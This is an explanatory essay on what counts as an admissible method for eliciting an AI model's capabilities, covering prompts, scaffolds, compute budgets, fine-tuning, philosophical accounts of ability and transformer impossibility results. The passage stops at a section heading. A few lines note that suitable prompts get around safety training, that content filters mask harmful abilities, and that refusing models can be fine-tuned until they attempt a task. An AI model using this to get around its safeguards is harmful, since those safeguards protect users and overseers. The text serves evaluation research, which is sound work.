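# What counts as an admissible elicitation method when testing whether an AI model has a capability

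## What elicitation is, and what a failed test shows

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show what it can do. An elicitation method is anything an evaluator does to or around the model for that purpose, from rewording a question to supplying tools, extra attempts or further training. Developers, government institutes and academic groups use these methods in capability evaluations, which test whether a model can carry out some task, such as proving a theorem, fixing a bug or breaking into a computer network. When the model fails, evaluators often conclude that it lacks the capability. This negative finding is only as reliable as the methods behind it, since a weak method can miss a capability the model has. A method that gives away the solution can also mislead evaluators, because the resulting success is weak evidence of the capability. The admissible class is the set of methods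 that a claim about a capability covers, and deciding which methods belong in it is difficult.

### What an evaluator can vary

A large language model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers fixed by training, and a recipe for computing with them. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token, which is added to the text before the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same input nearly always gives the same output.

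The sampling method alone can determine whether a model passes a test. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could give a wrong answer every time at temperature zero, even when sampling answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. The commenter said this explained some widely shared "failures" of GPT-3.

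The prompt is the text the model receives. It may contain only the question, or it may add a few worked examples, from which the model can pick up the pattern with no change to its weights. It may also ask for a chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps written out before the answer. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) recounts how researchers in 2022 raised models' mathematics scores by including worked reasoning in the prompt, and how others then got a similar effect by appending "let's think step by step". Holtzman and Tan advocate prompting as a research method, and their wider claim that it first unlocked nearly every major capability is open to argument, but this example is clear because only the prompt had changed.

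Much smaller changes can matter too. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested models on many paraphrases of the same instructions. One model, asked for a word without a certain letter, succeeded 4% of the time when the instruction ended in a full stop and 65% when it ended in a colon. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score by an average of 28 points and raised a larger model's, from the same family, by 46. These were small models of an earlier generation, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models.

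A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%, partly because its builders had put knowledge of the benchmark into it. Scaffolds do not always matter this much. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), swapping the model moved scores more than swapping the scaffold in nearly every test environment, but the comparison involved only two scaffolds and cannot show what a better third one would have added.

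Evaluators also set a budget, such as a cap on the tokens a model may use. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the point where published tests normally stop. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in its computer-security tests, models solved around 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

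Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. Unlike a prompt or a scaffold, it changes the model's weights, so if the model then passes the test, the training may have taught it the skill rather than brought out one it already had.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, while a propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) makes this difference exact with a statistical model from psychological testing. The probability that a system succeeds on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's level of some capability, b is the question's difficulty, and a > 0 sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability always rises with capability, and it is one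 half when θ equals b.

Unlike capabilities, propensities can harm performance when they are too strong as well as when they are too weak. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity is within a band. Suppose a system that prefers red objects to blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. Neither failure shows that the system cannot compare two sums. To measure such tendencies, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that ability would not be the obstacle. Elicitation aims instead to remove the effect of tendencies, so that any remaining failure reflects inability.

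A test of default behaviour can therefore be misleading when read as a test of capability. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) treats non-causal content, such as supernatural explanations, as something models have learned but do not express under standard prompts. When the experimenters asked for it outright, three models produced it in 80 to 87% of trials. The experimenters added this check after the main study and ran only 30 trials per model, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the results still show that the models could produce the content on request.

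### The best score within a class

After experimenting with GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) concluded that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," a remark evaluators still repeat. He reported that when the model seemed to fail, he usually found a prompt and settings that worked eventually.

Some notation makes the asymmetry precise. Let M be a model, T a task or a set of tasks, and E a class of elicitation methods. Let s(M, T, e) be the score that M would average on T under method e if the test went on indefinitely. Then

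C_E(M, T) = the maximum of s(M, T, e) over all methods e in E.

(If E is infinite and has no best method, C_E(M, T) is the least upper bound instead of the maximum.) A capability claim also needs a pass mark. M can do T, relative to E, if C_E(M, T) reaches that mark.

Evaluators try only a finite subset F of the methods in E. Since every method in F is also in E, the best score among the methods tried, C_F(M, T), is a lower bound on the best score in the class, C_E(M, T). The difference between the two is the elicitation gap. For the same reason, adding methods to E can raise C_E but never lower it. In the SWE-bench case above, an evaluator who tried only the simple scaffold would have had an elicitation gap of at least 29 points relative to the class of public scaffolds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this point to AI companies' evaluations of their own models,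 which give a lower bound because an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may get a higher score.

The closest published measure to C_E is MaxP, which *State of What Art?* defined as a model's best score over a set of instruction wordings. *Evalita-LLM* (2025) later used MaxP for a set of Italian tests. C_E extends the idea from wordings to sampling, scaffolds, budgets and training.

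The lower bound holds for true average scores, but evaluators see scores from a limited number of questions, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 100 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests each on its own 20 questions, the chance that at least one prompt gets 15 or more right is about 88%. The evaluator would probably report 75% or better for a model whose true rate is 50% on every prompt. *State of What Art?* recommends checking the winning prompt on fresh questions.

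Researchers disagree about whether the maximum is the right quantity to measure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability through average performance over a range of questions and prompts, and requires that it survive minor rewording. The two definitions can give very different results. On a rhyming task in *State of What Art?*, two models tied for the highest MaxP, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all wordings. *State of What Art?* lets the choice of measure depend on the purpose, which seems right. Someone who wants to misuse a model can search for a wording that works and keep using it, so the maximum is the relevant figure for that risk. The average is closer to what a member of the public gets from typing a question once.

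### Zero successes in a hundred runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on one task, with one prompt and fixed settings, and it never succeeds. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. For p = 3%, that is just under 5%. The evaluator can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, success rates above about 3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n runs with no success.

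*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact version of this calculation to tests for harmful answers. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If none of 2,100 does, the limit is 0.14%. These limits apply to prompts like those in the test, since the evaluator varied the prompt instead of repeating one.

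Even for the method tested, the 3% limit is weaker than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all hundred attempts in 13% of such tests. Given 100 new attempts, it would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, which could be enough for a user who can recognise the correct attempt. The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent, but at temperature zero the hundred runs are effectively the same run repeated.

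The calculation gives no limit for any other method. Its p is the success rate under this prompt with these settings, and the formula does not connect that rate to the rate under a different prompt, a better scaffold or a larger budget. Another hundred failures would lower the limit to about 1.5%, but only for the same method. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients the trial followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, so it cannot make up for a poor method of detection.

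### Three readings of "the model cannot do X"

The sentence "the model cannot do X" can mean three different things. On the observed reading, it means the model did not succeed with the methods the evaluators tried. This is a record of what happened, with at most a statistical margin, and anyone can check it by repeating the test.

The class reading is that no method in a stated class E would bring the model up to the pass mark. This is an inference about methods that nobody has tried, so it needs evidence beyond the failures themselves. One kind of evidence is a score that has stopped improving as the evaluators add effort. AISI notes that if the score is still rising when the test ends, the result is only a lower bound. A plateau is not conclusive either, because McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on the number of turns or a time limit can produce one that has little to do with the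 model.

The unrestricted reading is that no method of any kind would work. This is usually false, since a prompt can contain the solution and ask the model to copy it. Prompts can also strongly influence outputs without giving the answer away like this. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treated the prompt as a control input and searched for short strings that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. For the token that actually came next in passages from Wikipedia, a string of ten tokens or fewer was enough more than 97% of the time. Four or fewer were enough for some of the tokens the model had rated least likely. If forcing an output in this way does not count, the claim is about a narrower class of methods, and it has no definite content until someone specifies that class.

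Published research often draws conclusions much broader than its test results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. They did not rerun the experiments, so it is unknown how many of the broad claims are false.

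### The two errors

Under-elicitation is testing with methods too weak to show a capability that an admissible method would show. Gwern's remark is a warning against this. Gwern also says that sampling can prove a capability is present, but this holds only if the success comes from the model. If the method solves the task or contains the solution, the evaluator has supplied the answer, and the success is as uninformative as a failure under a bad prompt.

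An elicitation method can give away the answer without printing it in the prompt. In one arm of the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a model could submit up to 999 answers to a question and learned after each whether it was correct. On a question with five options, blind guessing without repeats would find the right answer by the fifth submission. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the knowledge test in their study, and they also ran every task without feedback on correctness. Such feedback may be fair when the answer is a working program, because a real user could run the program and see whether it works.

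METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has its evaluators look through a model's failures and set aside the spurious ones, which further development could easily fix. According to its elicitation guidelines, evaluators underestimate the model if they overlook a fixable failure and overestimate it if they excuse a real one as spurious.

Reducing the risk of missing a capability tends to increase the risk of crediting a model with one it lacks. Because C_E never falls as E grows, an evaluator who cared only about under-elicitation would admit every method, including prompts that contain the solution. C_E would then be close to its maximum for almost any model on almost any task with a written answer, so it would no longer distinguish a capable model from an incapable one. An admissible class therefore has to exclude some effective methods, and the grounds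 for excluding them depend on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

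## Philosophical accounts of what a model is able to do

### Which facts "can" depends on

Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, held that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts those are. He used himself as an example. An ape's larynx and nervous system prevent it from speaking Finnish. Lewis's did not prevent him, so in that sense he could speak it. But he had never learnt the language, so anyone looking for an interpreter in Helsinki would have been right to say that he could not. Both claims were true at the same time, because the first depended only on his anatomy and the second also depended on his lack of training.

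Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, built a theory of meaning on the same idea. The theory holds that "must" and "can" are always relative to some body of information or rules, which a speaker may spell out with a phrase such as "in view of the evidence". Something must be so if it follows logically from that body, and can be so if it is compatible with it.

Claims about what a model can do are likewise incomplete until they specify which facts are held fixed. If an evaluator holds fixed the weights, the prompt, the scaffold and a temperature of zero, the model can do almost nothing except what it did, and every failure counts as an inability. If only the weights are fixed, the model can produce nearly any text, since some prompt will lead to it. The admissible class contains whatever the evaluator may still vary, so choosing which facts to hold fixed determines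 the class. According to Lewis, fatalists conclude that nobody can do anything they don't do because they hold fixed facts that people normally leave out, such as the truth about what someone will later do. An evaluator who infers from one badly worded prompt that the model lacks an ability makes a similar mistake, by treating the wording as a fact about the model.

Ability seems to require more than compatibility with the facts. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, points out that his speaking Finnish is compatible with Donald Trump's being President, but that it would be absurd to say he can speak Finnish relative to that fact. He also objects that an ape's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with the facts about its larynx. Lewis could answer the ape objection by adding the laws of nature to the facts. But the laws would still allow someone who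 has never learnt Finnish to utter the right sounds by luck, which nobody would call an ability.

In notes published after his death, Lewis tried a different account, which Garrett also discusses. On this account, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it, meaning nothing that would prevent success and would still be there if things were slightly different. Garrett objects that no such obstacle prevents sitting and standing at the same time, yet nobody can do it. But the account does suit one sort of failed test. If a model fails only because its instruction ends in a full stop instead of a colon, the full stop is not an obstacle in Lewis's sense, because a slight change to the instruction would remove it.

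### Succeeding if one tried

Another account of ability, the simple conditional analysis, holds that a person is able to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried to. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the idea from Hume to G. E. Moore, whose 1912 version used "choose" instead of "try". Later philosophers preferred "try", partly because people do some things without choosing to. Trying is also arguably just another description of acting, so using it requires fewer assumptions about what happens in the mind beforehand.

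The standard counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets that makes him incapable of trying to take one from a bowl. He would succeed if he tried, so the analysis wrongly implies that he is able to take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) also describes a case in which the analysis wrongly implies that someone lacks an ability. A good golfer misses an easy putt. Because she tried and failed, the analysis implies that she was unable to hole it, but one miss doesn't show that she cannot hole such putts.

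Defenders of the analysis respond to the golf case by distinguishing specific from general ability. A tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court, she lacks that specific ability but still has the general ability to serve. Similarly, a failed run under one prompt is direct evidence about what the model can do under that prompt, but only indirect evidence about what it can do in general.

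This distinction does not resolve the case of the sweets. Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed in 2017 that a person is able to do A if some action is practically available to them and they would do A if they tried to do that action. On this account, the man with the aversion is unable to take a sweet because no such action is available to him. But the proposal does not explain what makes an action practically available, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a gap because availability is itself a notion of ability. Kittle argues that the proposal does not escape Lehrer's objection.

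Some philosophers instead treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it would survive a blow, and philosophers say the foam masks its fragility. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems.

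The concept of trying is harder to apply to machines. Kittle objects to analyses of ability that depend on trying by citing sentences such as "a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture", which people say even though an atmosphere cannot try to do anything. A conditional analysis of what models can do needs a substitute for trying that evaluators can check.

### Competence and performance

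Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer such a substitute and leave open whether models are agents. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, an evaluator has to decide what would count as success, such as judging every vase in a set correctly, and set the background conditions, such as the lighting and whether Kevin may pick the vases up. Harding and Sharadin call each vase a query. In a test of addition, a query is a pair of numbers, and the background conditions include the template that turns the pair into a prompt such as "What is 23 + 34?"

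Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying skill, from performance, the behaviour that depends on it. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Poor lighting or distraction can spoil a person's performance without removing the skill, so a failure does not establish a lack of competence. Harding and Sharadin think evaluators often overlook this. In one of their examples, researchers improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how software split the text into tokens.

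The distinction also affects comparisons between models. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because the same conditions may hold one model back more than another. Harding and Sharadin credit this point to the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who made it about comparisons between humans, animals and machines. They conclude that evaluators should look for the conditions in which each model does best. The designers of HELM, a large framework for comparing language models, used the same prompts for every model and argued that prompts are part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is a separate question from what its users can do with it.

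On its own, the distinction would let anyone excuse any failure by blaming an unknown factor. It is testable only if someone can say which change in conditions would lead to success.

### Success by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin describe what they call the orthodox account, on which a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries for X. They believe that most people who work on machine learning assume something like this. The account resembles C_E, the best score within a class, when the class admits every possible background condition.

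The account requires reliability, meaning success across many queries, because a system with no meaningful ability could still succeed once. Its example is UNIFORM, a system that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could give any answer that a language model gives, but if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular three-token answer is one in 125 trillion.

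Reliability does not rule out every coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, but only because it followed the instruction. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57. Kevin could also separate genuine vases from forgeries every time because he had memorised their labels, or because he was sorting them by wear and the forgeries were in worse condition.

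Such coincidences have occurred in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Researchers found that three simple rules explained much of its success, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where those rules give the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Both models scored high across many queries, so under the orthodox account they would count as having the ability unless evaluators changed the queries.

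### The conditional account and its test

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, which they call "trying". On their account, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the queries for X, it succeeds at X if it tries. They do not claim that anything in the model resembles a human will.

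Let B be a set of background conditions. For a query drawn at random, let T be the event that the model tries and S the event that it succeeds. On the orthodox account, the test is whether some B makes the overall success rate, P(S | B), high. On the conditional account, as Harding and Sharadin apply it, the test is whether some B makes the success rate among attempts, P(S | T, B), high.

The two probabilities distinguish methods that evaluators often group together. Worked examples in a prompt work partly by raising P(T | B), because they show which task to do. Harding and Sharadin say that a chain of thought raises P(S | T, B). Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers, to discourage harmful output. Harding and Sharadin think it mostly lowers P(T | B) for harmful tasks and leaves P(S | T, B) unchanged. Their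 evidence is that it changes the model's weights little, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it and that suitable prompts get around it.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying. The output must change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that alters the query (a relevant change), and stay the same when the change to the input leaves the query as it was (an irrelevant change).

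Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and a model that is adding should now answer 58. (The change has to alter the sum, which asking for 24 + 33 would not do.) Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant change, so the answer should still be 57. A model that responds in this way meets both conditions. A model could also meet them, and so count as trying to add, while getting the sums wrong, for example by answering 56 to the original question however it was worded and 57 after the relevant change.

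The instruction to output 57 whatever the question produces an output that fails the first condition, because replacing 23 with 24 doesn't change the answer. The request for a random number usually passes that condition, because a new draw is likely to differ from the old one, but it tends to fail the second. If the model picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, its answer will stay the same after one rewording with probability 1/11, and through three rewordings with probability 1/1,331. A careful evaluator would therefore make several irrelevant changes.

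Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test does not suit every task. In translation, almost any change to the input is a change to the query, so there are almost no irrelevant changes to make. Two different processes can also produce the same behaviour under every change an evaluator tries. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may then have to examine the computation inside the model.

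### The protocol and its verdicts

Harding and Sharadin turn the account into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Turn each query into an input, run it through the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, registered in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
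5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under some set of background conditions, conclude that it is able to do X. If there is no such set, conclude that it is not.

The two verdicts in step 5 need very different evidence. One good example is enough for a positive verdict, because the definition requires only that a suitable set of background conditions exists. A negative verdict requires that no set would work, but the evaluator has tried only some of them. A negative verdict therefore goes beyond the evidence unless the evaluator limits it to a stated class of conditions. The definition sets no such limit and allows prompts of any length and any amount of sampling.

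Step 4 can also bias the positive verdict. A model with a weak grasp of arithmetic may answer hard sums inconsistently, giving a different number each time the wording changes. The behavioural test counts these answers as failures to try. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 sums correctly and consistently, and gives shifting wrong answers to the other 40. Its overall success rate is 60%, but step 4 discards the 40 wrong answers and leaves 60 successes in 60 attempts, even though the discarded answers may have been the best the model could do.

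Harding and Sharadin warn that a verdict is less reliable when few attempts remain, but they do not say how many are enough. If only five remain and all succeed, the true success rate among attempts could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators who use the protocol should report P(S | B) and the share of discarded outputs alongside the success rate among attempts, so readers can see how much step 4 changed the result.

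### Where the model ends and the method begins

To separate background conditions from the model, an evaluator must decide what the model is. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be its weights together with its architecture, which specifies how to compute with those weights. In their view, the background conditions include the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling procedure, hidden instructions, content filters and tools. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, chosen because it suits how researchers test models.

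One general principle is that a feature counts as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test. The boundary of the model can then depend on who is testing it. A developer can switch off a content filter and test the model without it. Outsiders who can reach the model only through a website always test it with the filter on, so under this principle the filter is part of the model for them.

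Harding and Sharadin say that a model whose harmful answers are all blocked by a content filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. The filter masks the general ability, as foam packing masks the fragility of a glass. Testing a claim about a deployed model therefore means holding more facts fixed than testing a claim about its general ability. If users of a website can change only the prompt, then only the prompt should vary in a test of what the model can do on that website. Even memorised answers can count as evidence of ability in a particular deployment. Kevin, who is useless with new vases, could still work for an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has already seen.

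Harding and Sharadin treat especially complex scaffolds, such as those that chain many calls to a language model, as creating a new model. This fits poorly with their principle, since a complex scaffold can still vary from one test to the next. The distinction affects how to interpret Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores on SWE-bench Verified, one with a simple scaffold and one with the best public scaffold. If both scaffolds are background conditions, the test with the simple one under-elicited the model. If the better scaffold created a new model, the scores belong to two different systems and there was no elicitation gap between them. Harding and Sharadin do not say how complex a scaffold must be to create a new model.

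They make a sharper distinction for fine-tuning, which always produces a new model because it changes the weights. A fine-tuned model's success is therefore only indirect evidence about the original. The evidence is better when the fine-tuning used very little computing power compared with the original training, and they suggest that the amount required could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

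The line between prompting a model and changing its weights is easy to apply, but it does not match the line between eliciting a capability and teaching one. Suppose a model cannot translate a rare language until an evaluator puts a textbook of that language into the prompt. If a model is identified by its weights, this model could translate the language all along, given the right background conditions. If the evaluator instead trains it briefly on the same textbook, the result is a different model. Yet most people would say that the model learned from the textbook in both cases. A rule that allowed all prompts and no fine-tuning would therefore still allow some teaching.

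### When the method does the work

Harding and Sharadin expect the condition of trying to exclude prompts in which the model merely repeats information from the user. The condition excludes them only if the evaluator varies the question and the hint separately. Their account allows any function from queries to inputs to serve as a prompting strategy, and such a function can compute the answer. For 23 and 34, it might produce the prompt "The sum is 57. What is 23 + 34?" If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and applies the function again, the new prompt contains 58, and a model that only copies will answer 58. If the evaluator rewords the question, the model still answers 57, so it passes both conditions. But if the evaluator edits the finished prompt, replacing 23 with 24 and leaving 57 in place, the model answers 57 again and fails.

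A scaffold with a calculator raises the same problem. Suppose the scaffold works out each sum on the calculator and shows the result to the model, which repeats it. To find out whether the model is adding, an evaluator could make the calculator return 61 for 23 + 34 and see whether the model also answers 61. But Harding and Sharadin restrict the test to inputs that the model could meet in deployment, and a working calculator doesn't return wrong sums, so the model passes. If the model had instead decided to use the calculator and entered the right numbers, it would have shown a real ability to use a calculator, which is different from the ability to add.

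Even UNIFORM can pass, because the sampling procedure is a background condition and an evaluator may therefore attach a program that keeps drawing outputs until one equals the correct sum. If the sum is a single token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, this takes about 50,000 draws on average. The final answer is always correct, changes when the sum changes and stays the same when the wording changes, even though UNIFORM never uses its input.

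Harding and Sharadin could reply that addition is not the best explanation of UNIFORM's output, or that UNIFORM and the program together make a new model. Both replies are plausible, but both need a judgement about which component did the adding. The behavioural test cannot provide that judgement because it compares only inputs with outputs. Evaluators can get better evidence by replacing the component whose contribution is in doubt. If the scaffold does equally well with UNIFORM in place of the model, its success is no reason to credit the model with the capability.

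### A model that never tries

A model that refuses every request of a certain kind raises the same problem as Lehrer's man with the sweets. If it never attempts the task under any conditions, P(T | B) is zero and the success rate among attempts is undefined. Reading the definition as the plain "if … then" of logic does not help. A conditional with a false first part is true on that reading, so the model would be able to do everything it never tries. For example, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would count as able to add. The account must therefore also require the model to try on a good range of queries.

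Harding and Sharadin discuss a hypothetical version of this case, in which training has worked so well that no prompt can get a model to attempt hate speech. They are somewhat inclined to say that the training has removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and they are unsure whether this conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. As a possible fix, they borrow the idea of a practically available action from Mandelkern and colleagues. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out, given the input and the background conditions.

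This gives the philosophers' unexplained notion a number but does not set a threshold. Ordinary sampling gives almost every text some probability above zero, so hardly any action is wholly unavailable. The probability also depends on the prompt. Showing that an action is unavailable would require searching for the prompt that makes it most likely, and that search can fail just as a search for the capability can.

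If a model refuses every time it is tested, the results don't show that it lacks the ability. Step 4 of the protocol would discard every output, leaving nothing to judge in step 5. The evaluator can still report how rarely the model tried, which is evidence about its propensities. To learn whether the model could succeed, the evaluator may have to fine-tune it until it attempts the task. On Harding and Sharadin's account, any resulting success would belong to a new model, and it would reveal more about the original model the less training it took.

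## Impossibility theorems and the means they hold fixed

Unlike failed tests alone, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish that no method in a class would work, provided the class is defined exactly.

### Trisecting an angle

Ancient Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Nobody found one in about two thousand years, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none exists. The earlier failures were evidence only about the constructions people had tried, while Wantzel's proof covers every construction with those two tools, including ones too long for anyone to draw.

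The proof works because the tools allow only a few kinds of step. A construction starts with two points one unit apart, and every new point is a place where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle cross. Lines have equations of degree one and circles have equations of degree two, so the coordinates of a new point can be calculated from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that it satisfies. The allowed steps produce only numbers whose degree is a power of two, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8.

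Trisecting an angle of 60° would mean constructing the length x = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20°, gives

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

No fraction solves this equation, so it does not factor into simpler ones, and x has degree three. Three is not a power of two, so no sequence of permitted steps reaches x.

Slightly different tools make it possible to trisect any angle. A geometer can do it by making two marks on the straightedge and sliding it until the marks fall on given lines. Folding paper also works, because folds can solve cubic equations. Wantzel proved that no method in E, the class of constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, can trisect every angle. His proof does not cover the larger class that also allows a marked ruler.

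He also ruled out only a method that works for every angle. A right angle is easy to trisect because a 30° angle is easy to construct. Someone who tested only right angles would have seen no sign that some angles can't be trisected.

### One pass through a transformer

Researchers have proved similar results about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text in parallel, and each position draws on earlier ones through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities for the next token.

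Complexity theorists model such computations as circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen in sequence. A threshold gate tests whether at least k of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Counting, sorting and multiplication are all in TC0.

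Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied transformers that read n tokens and store each intermediate value in a number of bits proportional to log n. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce whatever such a transformer computes in one pass, so the transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Training cannot change this, because it holds for every setting of the weights. These transformers therefore cannot solve every system of linear equations in a single pass, unless TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

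The theorem's fixed conditions include the number of bits per value. The parity problem, for example, asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With log n bits per value, a transformer has enough precision to count the ones, so the theorem does not exclude parity. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a constant number of bits, one pass falls in a smaller class, AC0, which lacks threshold gates. No circuit in AC0 does noticeably better than guessing at parity on long random strings, and this result needs no unproved assumption.

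The theorem also assumes that the model must answer immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, although language models normally generate text this way. Prompting a model for intermediate steps is like marking the straightedge, because it permits a step that the proof excluded.

### What written steps add

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a chain of thought lets computations follow one another for as long as the chain continues. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n. Let TIME(t(n)) be the set of problems that a Turing machine, an abstract model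 of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left side holds because a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. The right side holds because an ordinary computer can run the transformer, and each new token requires it to look back over all the earlier ones. If t(n) is allowed to be any polynomial, both sides become P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Shorter chains give less:

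| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | Problems the transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages (patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise), but nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |

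According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the chain of thought.

The claim that "transformers with a chain of thought can solve every problem in P" therefore depends on a compute budget that few evaluators could provide. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² steps is a million tokens long and a chain of n³ steps is a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would often be impractical. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, also separates what a system's information and tools make possible from how much of that it can do within a stated budget.

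### Composing permutations of five objects

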